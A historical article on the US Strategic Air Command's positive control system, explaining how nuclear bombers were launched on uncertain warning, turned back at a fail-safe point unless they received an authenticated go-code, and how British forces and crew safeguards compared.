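# Positive Control and Fail-Safe Recall of Nuclear Bombers

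## Why bombers were launched before anyone had decided to attack

Positive control was the rule that nuclear-armed bombers in flight had to turn back unless they were ordered to continue. From 1958 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers, could send its aircraft towards the Soviet Union on a warning that might prove false. The crews flew as far as the fail-safe point, a set place on the route outside enemy territory, and went on to their targets only if they had received the go-code, a coded order to continue, by then. The Air Force called this arrangement "Fail Safe" until 1958.

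Positive control separated launching the bombers from ordering an attack, so a commander could launch them while the president was still deciding whether to attack. SAC wanted this separation because it feared its bombers would be destroyed on the ground while it waited for his decision.

### The danger on the ground

Strategic Air Command (SAC) was meant to deter the Soviet Union from attacking by making it expect that SAC would destroy it in return. SAC had 1,528 bombers and 766 refuelling tankers in 1957, and its staff grew from about 37,000 in 1946 to almost 283,000 in 1962, according to *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), SAC's official history of its alert operations. It had no long-range missiles on alert until October 1959.

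That reasoning works only if the bombers survive the first strike, and in the mid-1950s the Soviet Union was acquiring hydrogen bombs and the aircraft to carry them to American bases. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a secret study by the research organisation that advised the Air Force, concluded that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent any sizeable retaliation. Buying more bombers would not help much, since one atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many modern ones parked together. A large, unprotected force might even invite attack, because the Soviet Union could win only by striking first.

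Warning of an attack would be short and uneven. RAND expected SAC to have 30 bases in the United States in 1957, and it classed the warning at 15 of them as inadequate because they lay less than 300 nautical miles inside the radar line. With the radar system then planned, bombs would fall on a SAC base an average of 45 minutes after the enemy bomber crossed that line. These results came from hypothetical attacks worked out on paper, although RAND said that it had used low estimates of Soviet strength and generous ones of American readiness.

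SAC's first answer was ground alert, which kept bombers parked with fuel and weapons aboard and crews close enough to take off within minutes. SAC tested this from November 1956 to March 1957 at Hunter Air Force Base in Georgia, where two wings kept a third of their B-47 bombers and tankers ready around the clock. Planners weighed training, manpower and supplies in setting the same goal for the whole command. General Thomas Power, who took over SAC in July 1957, started ground alert on 1 October, before the last trials had finished.

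The alert force was small at first. In a letter to the Air Force chief of staff dated 21 October (Strategic Air Command, 1957), Power reported 129 bombers on alert with 138 weapons. The last of those in the United States could be airborne within two hours, and the first of those overseas within thirty minutes. He described getting a third of the force airborne in fifteen minutes as a goal not yet met, and he expected no faster reaction by January. In November he told the world's press that SAC had loaded bombers at the ends of runways and crews who could take off within 15 minutes, but by his own figures this could have been true of only part of the alert force. The share of SAC's bombers and tankers on alert rose from 11 per cent in 1957 to 20 per cent in 1959, one-third in 1960 and one-half in July 1961.

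Missiles gave SAC even less time to launch its bombers. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile. SAC could hope for a few hours' notice of a bomber attack at best. Power told his crews that November that missiles would cut the notice to a fraction of an hour, and Time's 1958 article *Fail Safe* gave the Air Force's best estimate as 15 minutes. The Security Resources Panel, a committee of outside experts, dated the missile threat to SAC to late 1959 in its *Report to the President*, delivered in November 1957. The panel wanted bombers that could react in 7 to 22 minutes, depending on the base, and a missile-detection radar network, which the United States did not yet have.

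According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, an overview of the Eisenhower administration's security papers, intelligence estimates tended to overstate Soviet progress, and Soviet deployment of these missiles lagged behind American deployment until the late 1960s. Planners in 1957 did not know this, and Soviet bombers were already a danger regardless of Soviet progress on missiles.

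Ground alert shortened the time a bomber needed to take off, but not the time a government needed to decide. Power complained in his October letter that readiness within thirty minutes was little use if he had to wait two hours for permission to use the weapons, or even to launch the bombers subject to recall (an explicit order to come home). He wanted the response to a hostile act to be "essentially automatic". *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Defense Department, describes the Soviet test as sharpening a worry that SAC already had. Warning time was falling, messages were slow, and decision-making was slower still, so SAC might have to launch before any order to strike existed.

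### Waiting or launching

Radar warnings were seldom certain, so speed was not the only problem. RAND pointed out that harmless-looking air traffic could turn out to be a raid and suspicious traffic could turn out to be friendly. In 1956, the air-defence command looked for raids by counting the unidentified aircraft on its board, a simple method that needed few resources but produced frequent false alarms.

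SAC's reaction depended on the general air-defence alerts. Those alerts disrupted civilian life, so commanders could declare them only on clear evidence, and RAND thought they were unlikely to have it before the bombs fell in a well-planned attack. SAC could expect to lose much of its force if it waited for certainty, but sending bombers to attack on doubtful evidence would sooner or later start a war over a false alarm.

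RAND's solution was to divide the response into steps. The early steps, such as calling in the crews, readying the aircraft and taking off, were inexpensive and reversible. SAC could take them on weak evidence and accept that the alarm would often be false. Final steps should wait for much stronger evidence. Between the two, RAND placed a take-off in fighting condition "with a fail-safe return procedure", under which the bombers would come back from a predesignated point unless they received an order to continue. Sending them off without that procedure came close to being the final decision, and it was the final decision if they could not be recalled at all.

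Missiles could not be launched as an early step because nobody could call them back. RAND also doubted that bombers could rely on quick take-offs to survive a missile attack. It thought such schemes assumed too much warning and too many bombers getting away in time, and it preferred to protect aircraft and crews from missiles with strong shelters. The fail-safe return, then, began mainly as a way to handle ambiguous warnings of *bomber* raids. SAC took it up in earnest after the Soviet missile test, when there was far less time available than the procedure's first advocates had in mind.

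### Two errors and two defaults

A force that launches on doubtful warning may strike without a valid order (a *wrongful attack*) or fail to strike when someone entitled to give the order has sent it (a *missed order*). Reducing the risk of one tends to increase the risk of the other, because a crew that demands more proof before continuing is less likely to attack by mistake but more likely to turn back when war has really begun.

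Messages get lost, so much depends on what a crew does when it hears nothing. Under *stop by default*, the crew halts unless it receives a signal to continue. Railways have long used this design in the dead man's throttle, a pedal or lever that the driver must keep pressed. If the driver collapses and releases it, the train brakes to a stop. Under *continue by default*, the crew keeps going unless it receives a signal to halt. A car on simple cruise control works this way. It holds its speed until the driver brakes or switches the control off, even if the driver faints.

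Under the second plan, SAC could have sent its bombers to their targets and radioed a recall if the warning proved false. But a single crew that missed the recall could have carried out a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. To illustrate the risk with invented numbers, suppose that SAC launches the 129 bombers of its first alert force on a false alarm, and that each crew independently has a 1 per cent chance of missing any given message. The probability that at least one crew misses the recall is 1 − 0.99¹²⁹, or about 73 per cent.

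If crews stop by default, the same radio faults do no harm in a false alarm, because a crew that hears nothing was meant to turn back anyway. In a real war, the faults would remove one or two bombers, on average, from a strike by 129. This is the best argument for the design SAC chose, because each missed order removes only one bomber from the strike, while a single wrongful attack could be a catastrophe. The argument holds even if the radios are fairly unreliable.

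Positive control was weaker where communication failures were not independent. An enemy who jammed the frequencies or destroyed the transmitters might cut off the whole force at once, and every bomber would then turn back because it had not received the go-code. The rule that prevented an accidental attack when communications failed also gave an enemy a reason to disrupt them. Whether positive control could deter anyone therefore depended on how reliably the go-code would get through.

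The rule that crews turned back unless ordered to attack protected against a false warning only during the first part of the flight, while there was still time to find out whether the warning was real. Once a crew had accepted a valid go-code and passed the fail-safe point, it would continue to the target unless recalled.

### What "fail-safe" means

The term "fail-safe" came from engineering. Time traced it to designers of aircraft and dangerous machinery, who had for decades assumed that any device that could fail would fail, and built it so that the failure would do little or no harm. The magazine's example was also the dead man's throttle.

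A fail-safe design assumes that something will break, and it protects only against the failures its designers anticipated. For the bombers, these were failures that kept crews from receiving usable orders, such as a dead radio, a garbled message or a destroyed headquarters. The turn-back rule gave no protection against a forged go-code that a crew believed, or against a crew that chose to attack on its own. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the US armed services), therefore claimed much more than "fail-safe" means when he called SAC's procedure foolproof, a remark reported in Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*.

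A train is usually safe once it stops, but a bomber has to keep flying, so its safe state was a long flight home, which required fuel, navigation and a usable runway. The railway device also works without the driver's help, whereas the bomber's crew had to remember and obey an instruction to turn back. Turning back is the safe outcome only if a wrongful attack is worse than a failure to carry out an ordered one. A force that went home whenever its radios failed was not obviously safe to someone who feared above all that the Soviet Union would doubt America's ability to retaliate.

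### Chronology

- September 1956: RAND describes a fail-safe return for bombers that take off on ambiguous warning.
- November 1956 to November 1957: SAC tests ground alert at bases in Georgia, Arkansas and Idaho.
- 26 August 1957: The Soviet Union announces its intercontinental missile test.
- 1 October 1957: Ground alert begins at several bases in the United States and overseas.
- 15 November 1957 to 15 January 1958: SAC tests whether it can pass the go-code by radio to bombers in flight.
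- 1 March 1958: The Air Force chief of staff instructs SAC's commander to launch the alert force automatically under "Fail Safe" in a defence emergency, as the U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* records.
- Late May 1958: An official briefs the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, on the procedure "formerly known as 'Fail Safe' and now christened 'Positive Control'".
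- January 1968: A B-52 with four nuclear weapons crashes near Thule in Greenland. Shortly afterwards SAC ends airborne alert, its practice of keeping armed bombers in the air. Its own history gives the rising cost and the arrival of dependable missiles as further reasons.
- 28 September 1991: On President George Bush's order, SAC takes its last bombers, about 40 of them, off ground alert.

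## From take-off to the fail-safe point

The order of 1 March 1958 gave General Power standing authority to launch the alert force before anyone had decided to attack. The Air Force chief of staff explained the order to the Joint Chiefs in a memorandum nine days later. He believed the American deterrent had lost much of its value because the air-defence command could give little early warning, the government had no quick way to decide, and SAC had lacked authority to launch the alert force.

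He argued for launching bombers on a doubtful warning because, unlike missiles, they could be called back if the alarm proved false. The radars planned for detecting missiles would be prone to false targets, so at first nobody could be certain that an attack was real. The United States would not want to fire its own missiles at that stage, but it could send up bombers, which would keep part of the retaliatory force safe in the air while commanders checked the warning.

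SAC briefed the crews on the turn-back rule before launch, so they needed no further message to call off the mission. The chief of staff reported that the go-code had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft in tests, and he claimed that a launch on a false alert would not carry "the slightest risk". This claim was too strong, if only because armed bombers could still crash.

One online transcription of this U.S. Air Force memorandum is dated 10 March 1956. That must be a mistake, because the memorandum's serial number, CSAFM-72-58, ends in 58 for 1958, and the chief of staff mentions radio tests that SAC did not begin until November 1957.

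### Warning and launch

Time described in 1958 how bombers on ground alert would be launched. Unidentified shapes would first appear on the radar line across northern Canada and Alaska, or on radar ships in the Atlantic and Pacific. Power or a deputy, in SAC's underground command post near Omaha, Nebraska, would then choose one of scores of prepared war plans and order any or all of about 70 bases to carry it out.

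The launch order went out by telephone line. According to Wainstein and colleagues, a controller at headquarters picked up a special handset and dialled a number that opened a loudspeaker in the control room of every SAC base in the United States. SAC allowed the alert force 15 minutes to react and wanted communications to take only a minute and a half of that time.

It is less clear how good the warning had to be. Time's account suggests that any unidentifiable radar contact was enough to send the crews off. *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (Murphy and Dean, 1958), in which the American and British governments compared their procedures for ordering nuclear attacks from British bases that June, records a stricter rule. SAC's commander could launch the alert force on "tactical warning", defined as information positively indicating that an attack was under way or had occurred.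 The chief of staff had written only of "a defense emergency", and his whole argument was about warnings that might turn out to be false. Time may have treated putting crews on alert and sending them off as a single step, or the two governments may have agreed on a definition that was more clear-cut than SAC's practice would have been.

By 1964 SAC was sending launch orders as short coded messages. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, released a checklist of them from a reconnaissance wing in Kansas. Its *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019) describes a B-52 crew answering the alarm and starting the engines while decoding the message. The message might be only an order to shut the engines down and wait in the aircraft. If it was "Red Dot 1", every bomber on daily alert took off for its positive control point, the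 later name for the fail-safe point. "Red Dot 2" launched the bombers that SAC had made ready since the crisis began, and "Red Dot 3" launched both groups together with a reserve. Crews could go beyond the positive control point only if they received "Red Dot 4", the order to execute the mission.

According to Time, SAC launched so many realistic practice alerts that crews always set out for the fail-safe point without knowing whether they were on a test. The alerts were good training, but they meant that a crew could not treat the launch itself as evidence of war and had to rely on the go-code.

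Headquarters could recall the bombers before they reached the fail-safe point. According to Time, this was overwhelmingly likely in a false alarm, because SAC would have identified the radar contact long before then. If crews received no recall, or did not hear it, they flew on to the point and turned back there. A missed recall on this part of the flight therefore wasted some fuel and a few hours. The weapons also stayed unarmed, since SAC permitted crews to arm them only beyond the fail-safe point.

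### What fixed the point

Each mission had its own fail-safe point. SAC had to place it far enough from the Soviet Union to avoid provoking a response, but far enough from home to give the government time to decide. The aircraft also needed enough fuel at that point to either continue or turn back.

Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told the National Security Council in May 1958 that SAC planned these operations carefully to avoid alerting the Soviet early-warning system. The fail-safe point therefore had to lie short of both the Soviet border and the radar's reach. Otherwise, an American precaution against false alarms could have alarmed Moscow. Murphy and Dean describe the alert force as flying prearranged routes towards its targets and stopping at "a specified line". Each crew's own point was presumably where its route met that line.

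The distance from base to the fail-safe point set the time available for a decision. Suppose, with invented distances, that two bombers take off together and fly at 500 knots (nautical miles per hour). The first starts 2,000 nautical miles from its fail-safe point, so the president has four hours to decide before its crew turns back. The second starts from an overseas base only 1,000 nautical miles from the same point, so the president has two hours. A government that wanted to use the whole force would have to decide before the bombers with the shortest flight turned back.

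Several steps had to fit into that period. In the American procedure that Murphy and Dean described, the secretary of defence told the president what was happening while the Joint Chiefs sent prepared alert messages to commanders around the world. If the president authorised an attack, the Joint Chiefs ordered the war plans into effect and told commanders they could use atomic weapons. SAC headquarters then had to send the go-code to each aircraft, where the crew had to check it. Time reported that if the president was "out of action", a group of senior officials in Washington could give the order instead.

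Moving the fail-safe point closer to the target would have given SAC more time, but the bombers would have flown into radar coverage. SAC could also have gained time by having the crews wait.

### Eisenhower's question

Crews had instructions to return promptly to their bases if they reached the fail-safe point without orders. At a National Security Council meeting on 3 April 1958, President Eisenhower asked whether they could instead stay in the air for a set time within a set area, so that an order could still reach them.

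Quarles brought the Joint Chiefs' answer to the council at the end of May. They agreed that it would be desirable for a bomber to be able to receive the go-code at the last possible moment, but fuel limited how long bombers could wait. To cover all its targets, SAC already planned to fly each aircraft to its maximum range, with minimum reserves for reaching the base where it would land after the attack. Unless the winds were extremely favourable, only a small percentage of the force could have circled and waited. Eisenhower accepted the answer.

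In an example with invented figures, a bomber cruising at 500 knots reaches its fail-safe point with fuel for seven and a half hours. The target is 2,000 nautical miles ahead, which takes four hours, and the landing base is 1,500 nautical miles beyond the target, which takes three more. That leaves half an hour in reserve, so an hour's wait at the fail-safe point would leave the bomber half an hour short of the fuel it needs to reach the base.

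If the crew circle for an hour and then receive the go-code, they have six and a half hours of fuel for a seven-hour flight and would run out 250 nautical miles short of the landing base. To keep the half-hour reserve, SAC would have to shorten the planned flight by 500 nautical miles by choosing a nearer target or landing base. The longest possible wait is the number of hours of fuel left on reaching the fail-safe point, minus the reserve and the remaining flying time. In 1958, the Joint Chiefs reported that this wait was roughly zero for most of the force.

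The example slightly overstates the fuel used in waiting, because a circling crew can fly slowly and burn less per hour than at cruising speed. Suppose that home is 2,500 nautical miles, or five hours, behind the same bomber. The crew could circle for two hours and still get home with their reserve intact. The council's minutes imply but do not state that waiting would have ended the crew's ability to carry out the planned attack long before it threatened their return from a false alarm.

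The fail-safe point was a deadline for the government as well as for the crew, because a late go-code also left the bomber with less fuel. If the code reached this crew half an hour after they had turned for home, they would need another half-hour to get back to the point, and would have used up the same hour of fuel.

The bombers were short of fuel partly because SAC chose to use it for range. SAC could have kept an hour's fuel in reserve by giving up its most distant targets or by refuelling the bombers again from tanker aircraft on the way. The Joint Chiefs claimed only that the existing war plans did not allow for waiting, not that waiting was impossible in principle.

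### Turning back or circling

In 1958, most of the bombers could not have circled at the fail-safe point to wait for orders, though later accounts often say they did. Eisenhower asked for very nearly this arrangement, and the Joint Chiefs told him that most of the aircraft lacked the fuel for it. Yet Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, a document collection he edited for the National Security Archive, writes that under the system Eisenhower approved that year the bombers "would orbit" near the Arctic until ordered either to bomb or to go home.

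In documents of the time, both the chief of staff, in March, and Air Force briefers, on 9 July, described a prompt return. The briefers were asking Eisenhower to let SAC carry complete nuclear weapons on practice launches. According to the *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958), crews on these launches would fly their war routes under positive control and return home "at or before a pre-determined point". Wainstein and colleagues, who describe the system as it stood when a new set of radio stations came into service in March 1960, also say that the bombers turned back automatically. Turning back was therefore the rule from 1958 until at least 1960 for bombers launched from ground alert.

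Airborne alert worked differently, because these bombers took off to wait in the air. The July briefing set out a trial in which a B-52 would leave Loring Air Force Base in Maine every six hours and stay up for 20 hours. It would have enough fuel to reach a target in the Soviet Union for about 18 of those hours, but not for the last two, on the way home. Dividing 18 hours by the six-hour interval gives three bombers always within reach of their targets, the figure the briefers gave Eisenhower. For two hours out of every six, a fourth would also be in the air, but without enough fuel to reach a target.

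Headquarters could send these crews the go-code at any time in the 18 hours, rather than only before a fixed point at which they had to attack or turn back. Crews still needed an order to attack, and a crew that received no code flew the rest of the circuit and landed.

SAC needed extra aircraft and fuel to maintain this margin. In a test from March to June 1959, it kept five B-52s in the air around the clock on 24-hour sorties, supported by ten tankers, according to the Strategic Air Command history. SAC could do this for a few bombers at a time, but could not have done it for the 200 or so that stood on ground alert in the summer of 1958.

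There is less evidence for the 1960s. The National Security Archive describes bombers from both ground and airborne alert as circling at their positive control points until the Joint Chiefs sent an order to attack. This is a general summary of SAC's practice, not a quotation from the 1964 checklist, and it gives no fuel figures. It fits the airborne alert force, which had been flying long sorties for years. It is less certain for ground alert, but possible, since SAC could have rearranged its fuel and targets after 1958.

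The purpose of waiting had also changed by then, if the Archive is right. In 1958 Quarles had assured the council that SAC's routes would keep the bombers from alerting Soviet radar. The Archive describes bombers circling during a slowly worsening crisis so that Soviet leaders would see them and believe the United States was serious, which they could not have done from the same place.

### After the go-code

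A crew that heard nothing by the fail-safe point had to turn back. Once a crew had accepted a valid go-code and flown past the point, it was to continue the attack unless it received a recall.

Time reported that headquarters could reverse the order and call the aircraft home "all the way to bomb-drop point", and presented this as a further safeguard. It was much weaker than the automatic return. A bomber whose radio failed before the fail-safe point would turn back, but one whose radio failed after it had received the go-code and passed that point would continue to its target. Once the go-code was sent, positive control carried the same kind of risk as the earlier example, in which invented figures gave about a 73 per cent chance that at least one crew would miss a recall.

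The recall would have travelled over the same kind of radio links as the go-code. Wainstein and colleagues record that SAC wanted its own controllers to handle "go" instructions, recalls and diversions on one system. They also warn that nuclear explosions might black out SAC's high-frequency radio, and that an attack could destroy the transmitters, which stood unprotected at fixed sites.

How much this mattered depended on why the government wanted the bombers back. If it had ordered an attack because of a false warning and then discovered the mistake, no bombs would have fallen yet, and the transmitters would probably still be working. If a real war had begun and the two sides agreed to stop, the recall would have to get through after the explosions had started. The recall was therefore more likely to work after a mistaken order than at the end of a real war, but no one could count on it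 reaching every crew in either case.

The form the recall took is also uncertain. The 1964 checklist includes a message called "Red Dot 7, Strike Execution Big Jump", which the National Security Archive says "may have been" an order to terminate the attack, but this is a guess from the code name. The messages for launching and executing the war plan are much better documented than any message for stopping it.

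Some crews might never have had the protection of the fail-safe point. The Archive presumes that in a surprise attack SAC could have sent Red Dot 4 while the bombers were still on the ground. They would then have flown straight to their targets, without pausing at the positive control point or needing a second order. Launching and attacking were separate steps only if SAC sent the launch message first and the attack message later.

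The safeguards on the weapons offered little protection against a mistaken order. The July 1958 briefing listed several steps that a crew had to take before dropping a live bomb, including removing by hand a locking pin that SAC kept sealed in peacetime. These steps made it very unlikely that a bomb would fall and explode by accident, but a crew that believed it had a genuine order to attack would have carried them out.

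### Why missiles could not work this way

There could be no positive control for intercontinental missiles, as Burr notes, because a missile needed no further order to continue to its target once it was launched. In the 1964 procedure, the Red Dot 4 message that released the bombers from their positive control points also launched the missiles. Until that message came, the bombers could fly towards their targets, while the missiles had to stay where an enemy could hit them.

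With missiles, leaders therefore again had to choose between waiting for certainty and attacking on a doubtful warning, a choice that positive control had made easier for bombers. In a July 1960 paper that Burr reproduces, the staff of the National Security Council expected the northern radar line to give enough warning of a bomber attack for the president to decide and for SAC to get its bombers into the air. The new missile-warning radars would give 15 minutes at best. The staff doubted that American policy would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on a radar warning alone, and they wanted a network of sensors to confirm that enemy weapons had exploded.

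Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defence in 1961, left a mixed record on launching on warning. That November he told a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, send the order, and launch all of SAC's alert aircraft and many of its Atlas missiles. Burr doubts this was feasible, because the early Atlas missiles were slow to prepare. Yet a witness later recalled McNamara furiously telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 missiles.

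His answer in that second account was missiles that could survive an attack, so that nobody would need to fire them early. This was close to RAND's preference for protecting bombers in strong shelters. Crews could launch the Minuteman missile within seconds from an underground silo, which made it possible either to wait out an attack or to fire early. In 1979 the United States added a specific launch-on-warning option to its nuclear war plan. That option had no equivalent of the fail-safe point, so the whole decision had to come between the warning and the launch.

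### The British bombers

Britain faced the same danger with less time and distance. Its nuclear force in these years consisted of the V-bombers, three types of jet called the Valiant, Vulcan and Victor. They carried Britain's own weapons, but the Royal Air Force planned their use jointly with SAC.

The Royal Air Force could expect very little warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SAC's Kissing Cousins* (1964) put it at four to eight minutes at least, and perhaps as much as fifteen. The RAF therefore concentrated on getting the bombers off the ground. The newsreel *Scramble in Two Minutes* shows four Vulcans at Scampton in eastern England taking off just over two minutes after the alarm, helped by a starter that ran up all four of an aircraft's engines at once. Such scrambles were public displays meant to impress, and four crews who knew a test was coming are a poor guide to how the whole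 force would have performed in worse conditions. In a crisis the force could also scatter to more than fifty airfields, with no more than four bombers at each.

In June 1958, Murphy and Dean set out the British and American procedures for launching nuclear attacks from Britain. Under the British procedure, bombers already at readiness would be available for "instant retaliatory action" on tactical warning, while the rest of the force prepared to follow. The prime minister and the president would speak personally and decide jointly whether to attack. If they decided to attack, the prime minister would authorise the chairman of Britain's Chiefs of Staff Committee to carry out the war plans.

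In the American outline, SAC's bombers could not pass a certain line without further instructions. The released British outline contains no such line, but government censors removed most of the paragraphs on tactical warning, where it would belong, so its absence does not show whether British crews had a turning point.

The joint decision also covered SAC's own bombers in Britain, where positive control had a diplomatic use. The American outline allowed SAC's commander to launch his alert force on tactical warning, but called for a joint decision before committing the forces in Britain to an attack. SAC could launch its bombers to protect them while the two leaders were still talking. Without the turn-back rule, SAC would have had to either leave its aircraft exposed until the call ended or commit them to an attack before the prime minister had agreed.

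The British system relied more on direct voice communication. Bomber Command's commander could talk directly to crews on the ground or in the air, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A correspondent who visited a Vulcan base in December 1964 wrote in NZPA's *R.A.F. Safety System Is Simple*, a report for New Zealand newspapers, that a voice order alone would be enough for a crew to arm their weapon, and that the aircraft's captain was responsible for releasing it. He contrasted this with the keys, locks and cross-checks of the American system.

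That picture is probably too simple. Michael Robinson commanded a squadron of Victors during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 26* (2001), he recalls that his crews carried authorisation codes along with their routes and targets. The codes suggest that crews were expected to check an order against them, whether or not it came by voice. The correspondent may have been told only about the last step, or the procedure may have changed in the intervening two years.

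Robinson's account also shows how the British force could respond to danger without taking off. On the afternoon of 27 October 1962, every available Victor at his base was loaded with a thermonuclear bomb, with its crew strapped in and five minutes from launch. After several hours, the controller relaxed this to fifteen minutes' readiness. Anyone parked in a lay-by on the main road beside the airfield could see the bombers and hear the loudspeakers announce each change of readiness. SAC had B-52s circling under positive control that day. The British kept their bombers on the ground, where they used no fuel and crews stayed put unless ordered to launch, but a missile could still have destroyed them.

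## How a crew knew the order was real

Under the turn-back rule, a crew that heard nothing turned back, but a crew that heard an order had to decide whether to believe it. The order might have come from a Soviet transmitter imitating SAC, a controller who sent the wrong message, or an American officer acting on his own. The crew's defence was authentication, which means checking that a message comes from someone entitled to send it and that nobody has altered it.

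SAC kept its methods secret, and much of the detail is still missing from the public record, which consists of a few descriptions by journalists, pilots and historians. These descriptions span about three decades and do not always match.

### Checking the message

SAC gave headquarters and the crews the same secret codes before take-off, so that a crew could check any order it received by radio. Air Force Magazine's *On Alert* (1988), a report from two SAC bases, describes the briefcases in which planners packed each bomber's routes and targets, along with codes for telling whether an order to attack was valid. Lacklen, who flew from Loring in Maine after returning from Vietnam, recalls the procedure in *Nuclear War*. Headquarters in Omaha would radio the go-code, and the crew, perhaps circling over the Arctic, would open top-secret decoders to check it and was to attack only if it was valid.

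Time reported in 1958 that a crew receiving a coded order such as "Implement Plan Red Fox Eight" had to check it with their base, cross-check the message and the frequency in case it was a decoy, and then wait for one more order confirming it. In a later article, Time added that the order had to be spoken, that every pilot had to receive it individually, and that officers at several levels of command had to authenticate it.

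It is unclear whether crews ever followed all these steps. In 1958 the magazine was defending SAC against Soviet propaganda about its flights, so it had reason to stress the safeguards. Wainstein and colleagues mention only one go-code in the 1960 system, and the National Security Archive says one message, Red Dot 4, was enough to release the bombers in 1964. SAC may have dropped the confirming order, or later writers may have left it out.

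A second, confirming order would have caught a one-off mistake, such as a controller reading out the wrong line. It would have done little against a forger who had stolen the codes, since he could probably forge the confirmation too. It would also have caused more crews to turn back during a real war. The Air Force reported from its tests that a message had a 95 per cent chance of arriving. If a crew needed two messages, and each had that chance independently, only about 90 per cent of crews would get both. In a force of 129 bombers, the number that turned back would rise from about six to about thirteen.

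A crew needed a working two-way radio to check an order with its base. SAC used a simpler arrangement in Head Start, the airborne alert trial at Loring in late 1958, according to Burr's (2010) notes to three Air Force films. Headquarters sent crews frequent "Foxtrot" messages that needed no answer, but a "no test" Foxtrot message would have committed them to combat. The routine messages gave crews practice and showed that their radios worked. A real order would have looked much like these messages, so the crew had to read its contents correctly.

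One reason to have several people check an order was that one person might misread it. Under SAC's "two-person concept", as Air Force Magazine explains, nobody worked alone where they might control or reach a nuclear weapon, and a B-52 carried a crew of six. To use invented figures, if two crew members each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading a code, and their errors are independent, the chance that both misread it is one in a million. A second reader doesn't help, however, if the same misprint in a codebook misleads them both.

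A crew also had to understand what a genuine order meant. This mattered more in the 1970s and 1980s, when separate messages for each attack option replaced Red Dot 4. A crew could authenticate one of these messages correctly and still attack the wrong targets. The National Security Archive notes how hard it was to keep the messages simple enough that crews would not misapply them.

### What a matching code proves

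If the code in a message matches the code on board, the sender almost certainly had the code. If the code is an eight-digit number, for example, a forger who knows nothing about it has one chance in 100 million of guessing it, and radio noise is no more likely to produce it by accident. An enemy would have a better chance of sending a false order by stealing the code than by guessing it.

The secret also meant that crews did not have to trust every radio station between them and Omaha. In SAC's tests of 1957 and 1958, headquarters passed the go-code through the Air Force's global network to ground stations, which relayed it to the aircraft. An operator at one of these stations could lose or delay the message but could not forge a valid one unless he already had the code.

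A matching code did not prove that the sender was entitled to use it. Someone who had stolen the codes, or an officer with access to them who had decided to start a war, could have sent a message that the crew could not tell from a genuine one. SAC had to deal with this danger further up the chain of command, and the crew had to trust that it had done so. Even a properly authorised order might not have come from the president personally, because Eisenhower had delegated authority to some commanders in advance for emergencies.

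A matching code also does not prove that the person who gave the order judged rightly. A president who believed a false warning could issue a valid go-code, and no check on board the aircraft would have revealed the mistake. A crew that insisted on judging the president's reasons for itself would have been dangerous in a different way.

Because crews carried the code with them, they could look at it before any order came. A sealed packet would show an inspector afterwards whether it had been opened, but the seal could not prevent a crew from opening it. If all the crews held the same code, one crew that opened its packet early could broadcast a valid order to the others. SAC could have reduced this danger by giving each crew a different code, but headquarters would then have had to send a separate message to each aircraft. It is unclear from public accounts which it chose. The Red Dot messages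 applied to whole groups of bombers at once, which suggests that many crews shared at least some of the same code material.

A recall needed authentication as well. A Soviet operator with good English could have stopped an American attack if crews obeyed any voice telling them to come home. But crews who required a code might fly on after hearing a genuine recall that was garbled. Because rejecting a genuine recall could lead to a wrongful attack, while believing a forged one would stop crews from carrying out a real order, there was a case for accepting a recall on weaker evidence than a go-code. However, a country under attack has a strong reason to forge recalls, and SAC could hardly have deterred anyone if its crews turned back too easily.

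### What stopped a crew that had no code

Authentication protected against people who tried to deceive the crew, but it did nothing to stop a crew that chose to attack without an order.

The Air Force made the film *SAC Command Post* in 1963 and 1964 to calm fears of unauthorised attacks. It was responding to novels and films in which an accident or a mad officer starts a nuclear war. *SAC Command Post* shows the underground headquarters near Omaha and the gold telephone that would relay the president's orders. It also covers positive control and explains that crews had to act together to drop bombs or launch missiles, beginning by authenticating the order.

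The Air Force never used the film publicly, and Burr found no document explaining why. He suggests that a film advertising SAC's readiness for war may have become awkward once President Lyndon Johnson was seeking steadier relations with Moscow.

The film leaves out how far a bomber crew could act on its own. Burr contrasts it with a 2003 memoir by Don Clawson, a B-52 pilot, who wrote that the "total reliance on the B-52 combat crew force's integrity amazes me today". Clawson said that films such as *Dr. Strangelove* had given the B-52 an electronic interlock that kept the crew from arming and dropping the weapons, but that "there was no such system" in reality.

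If Clawson was right, the film's claim that crews "could not" drop their bombs alone meant only that crew members would need one another's help. His account is one pilot's recollection, published about forty years after the events, but it fits the July 1958 briefing to Eisenhower, in which the bomb's safeguards included a sealed pin that the crew could pull out by hand.

SAC relied mainly on people watching each other. A pilot who wanted to attack would have had to persuade or overpower the rest of his crew. From 1962, the Personnel Reliability Program closely monitored everyone who worked around nuclear weapons. Air Force Magazine also mentions procedures to keep crews from arming weapons or entering enemy territory without authority, but does not describe them. If one missile crew tried to launch without an order, another crew miles away could prevent it. The magazine mentions nothing comparable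 for a bomber already in flight.

This reliance on the crew mattered more after 1958 because the bombs had changed. Older bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion until someone inserted their nuclear components, so SAC could fly practice missions without those components. The new "sealed-pit" weapons were complete and ready for war. Eisenhower did not allow the Head Start bombers to carry nuclear weapons until mid-October 1958, some weeks after the trial began. From then on, crews flying in the trial needed only permission to carry out a nuclear attack.

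Crews could also have refused a valid order, and SAC had little more power to make them attack than to stop a crew from attacking without a valid code. Lacklen writes that his navigators assured him, only half joking, that they had the charts to fly to Rio de Janeiro instead. He reasoned that by the time a go-code came, deterrence would already have failed, and American missiles would have hit the targets before the bombers arrived.

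### Fighter-bombers in Korea and on Okinawa

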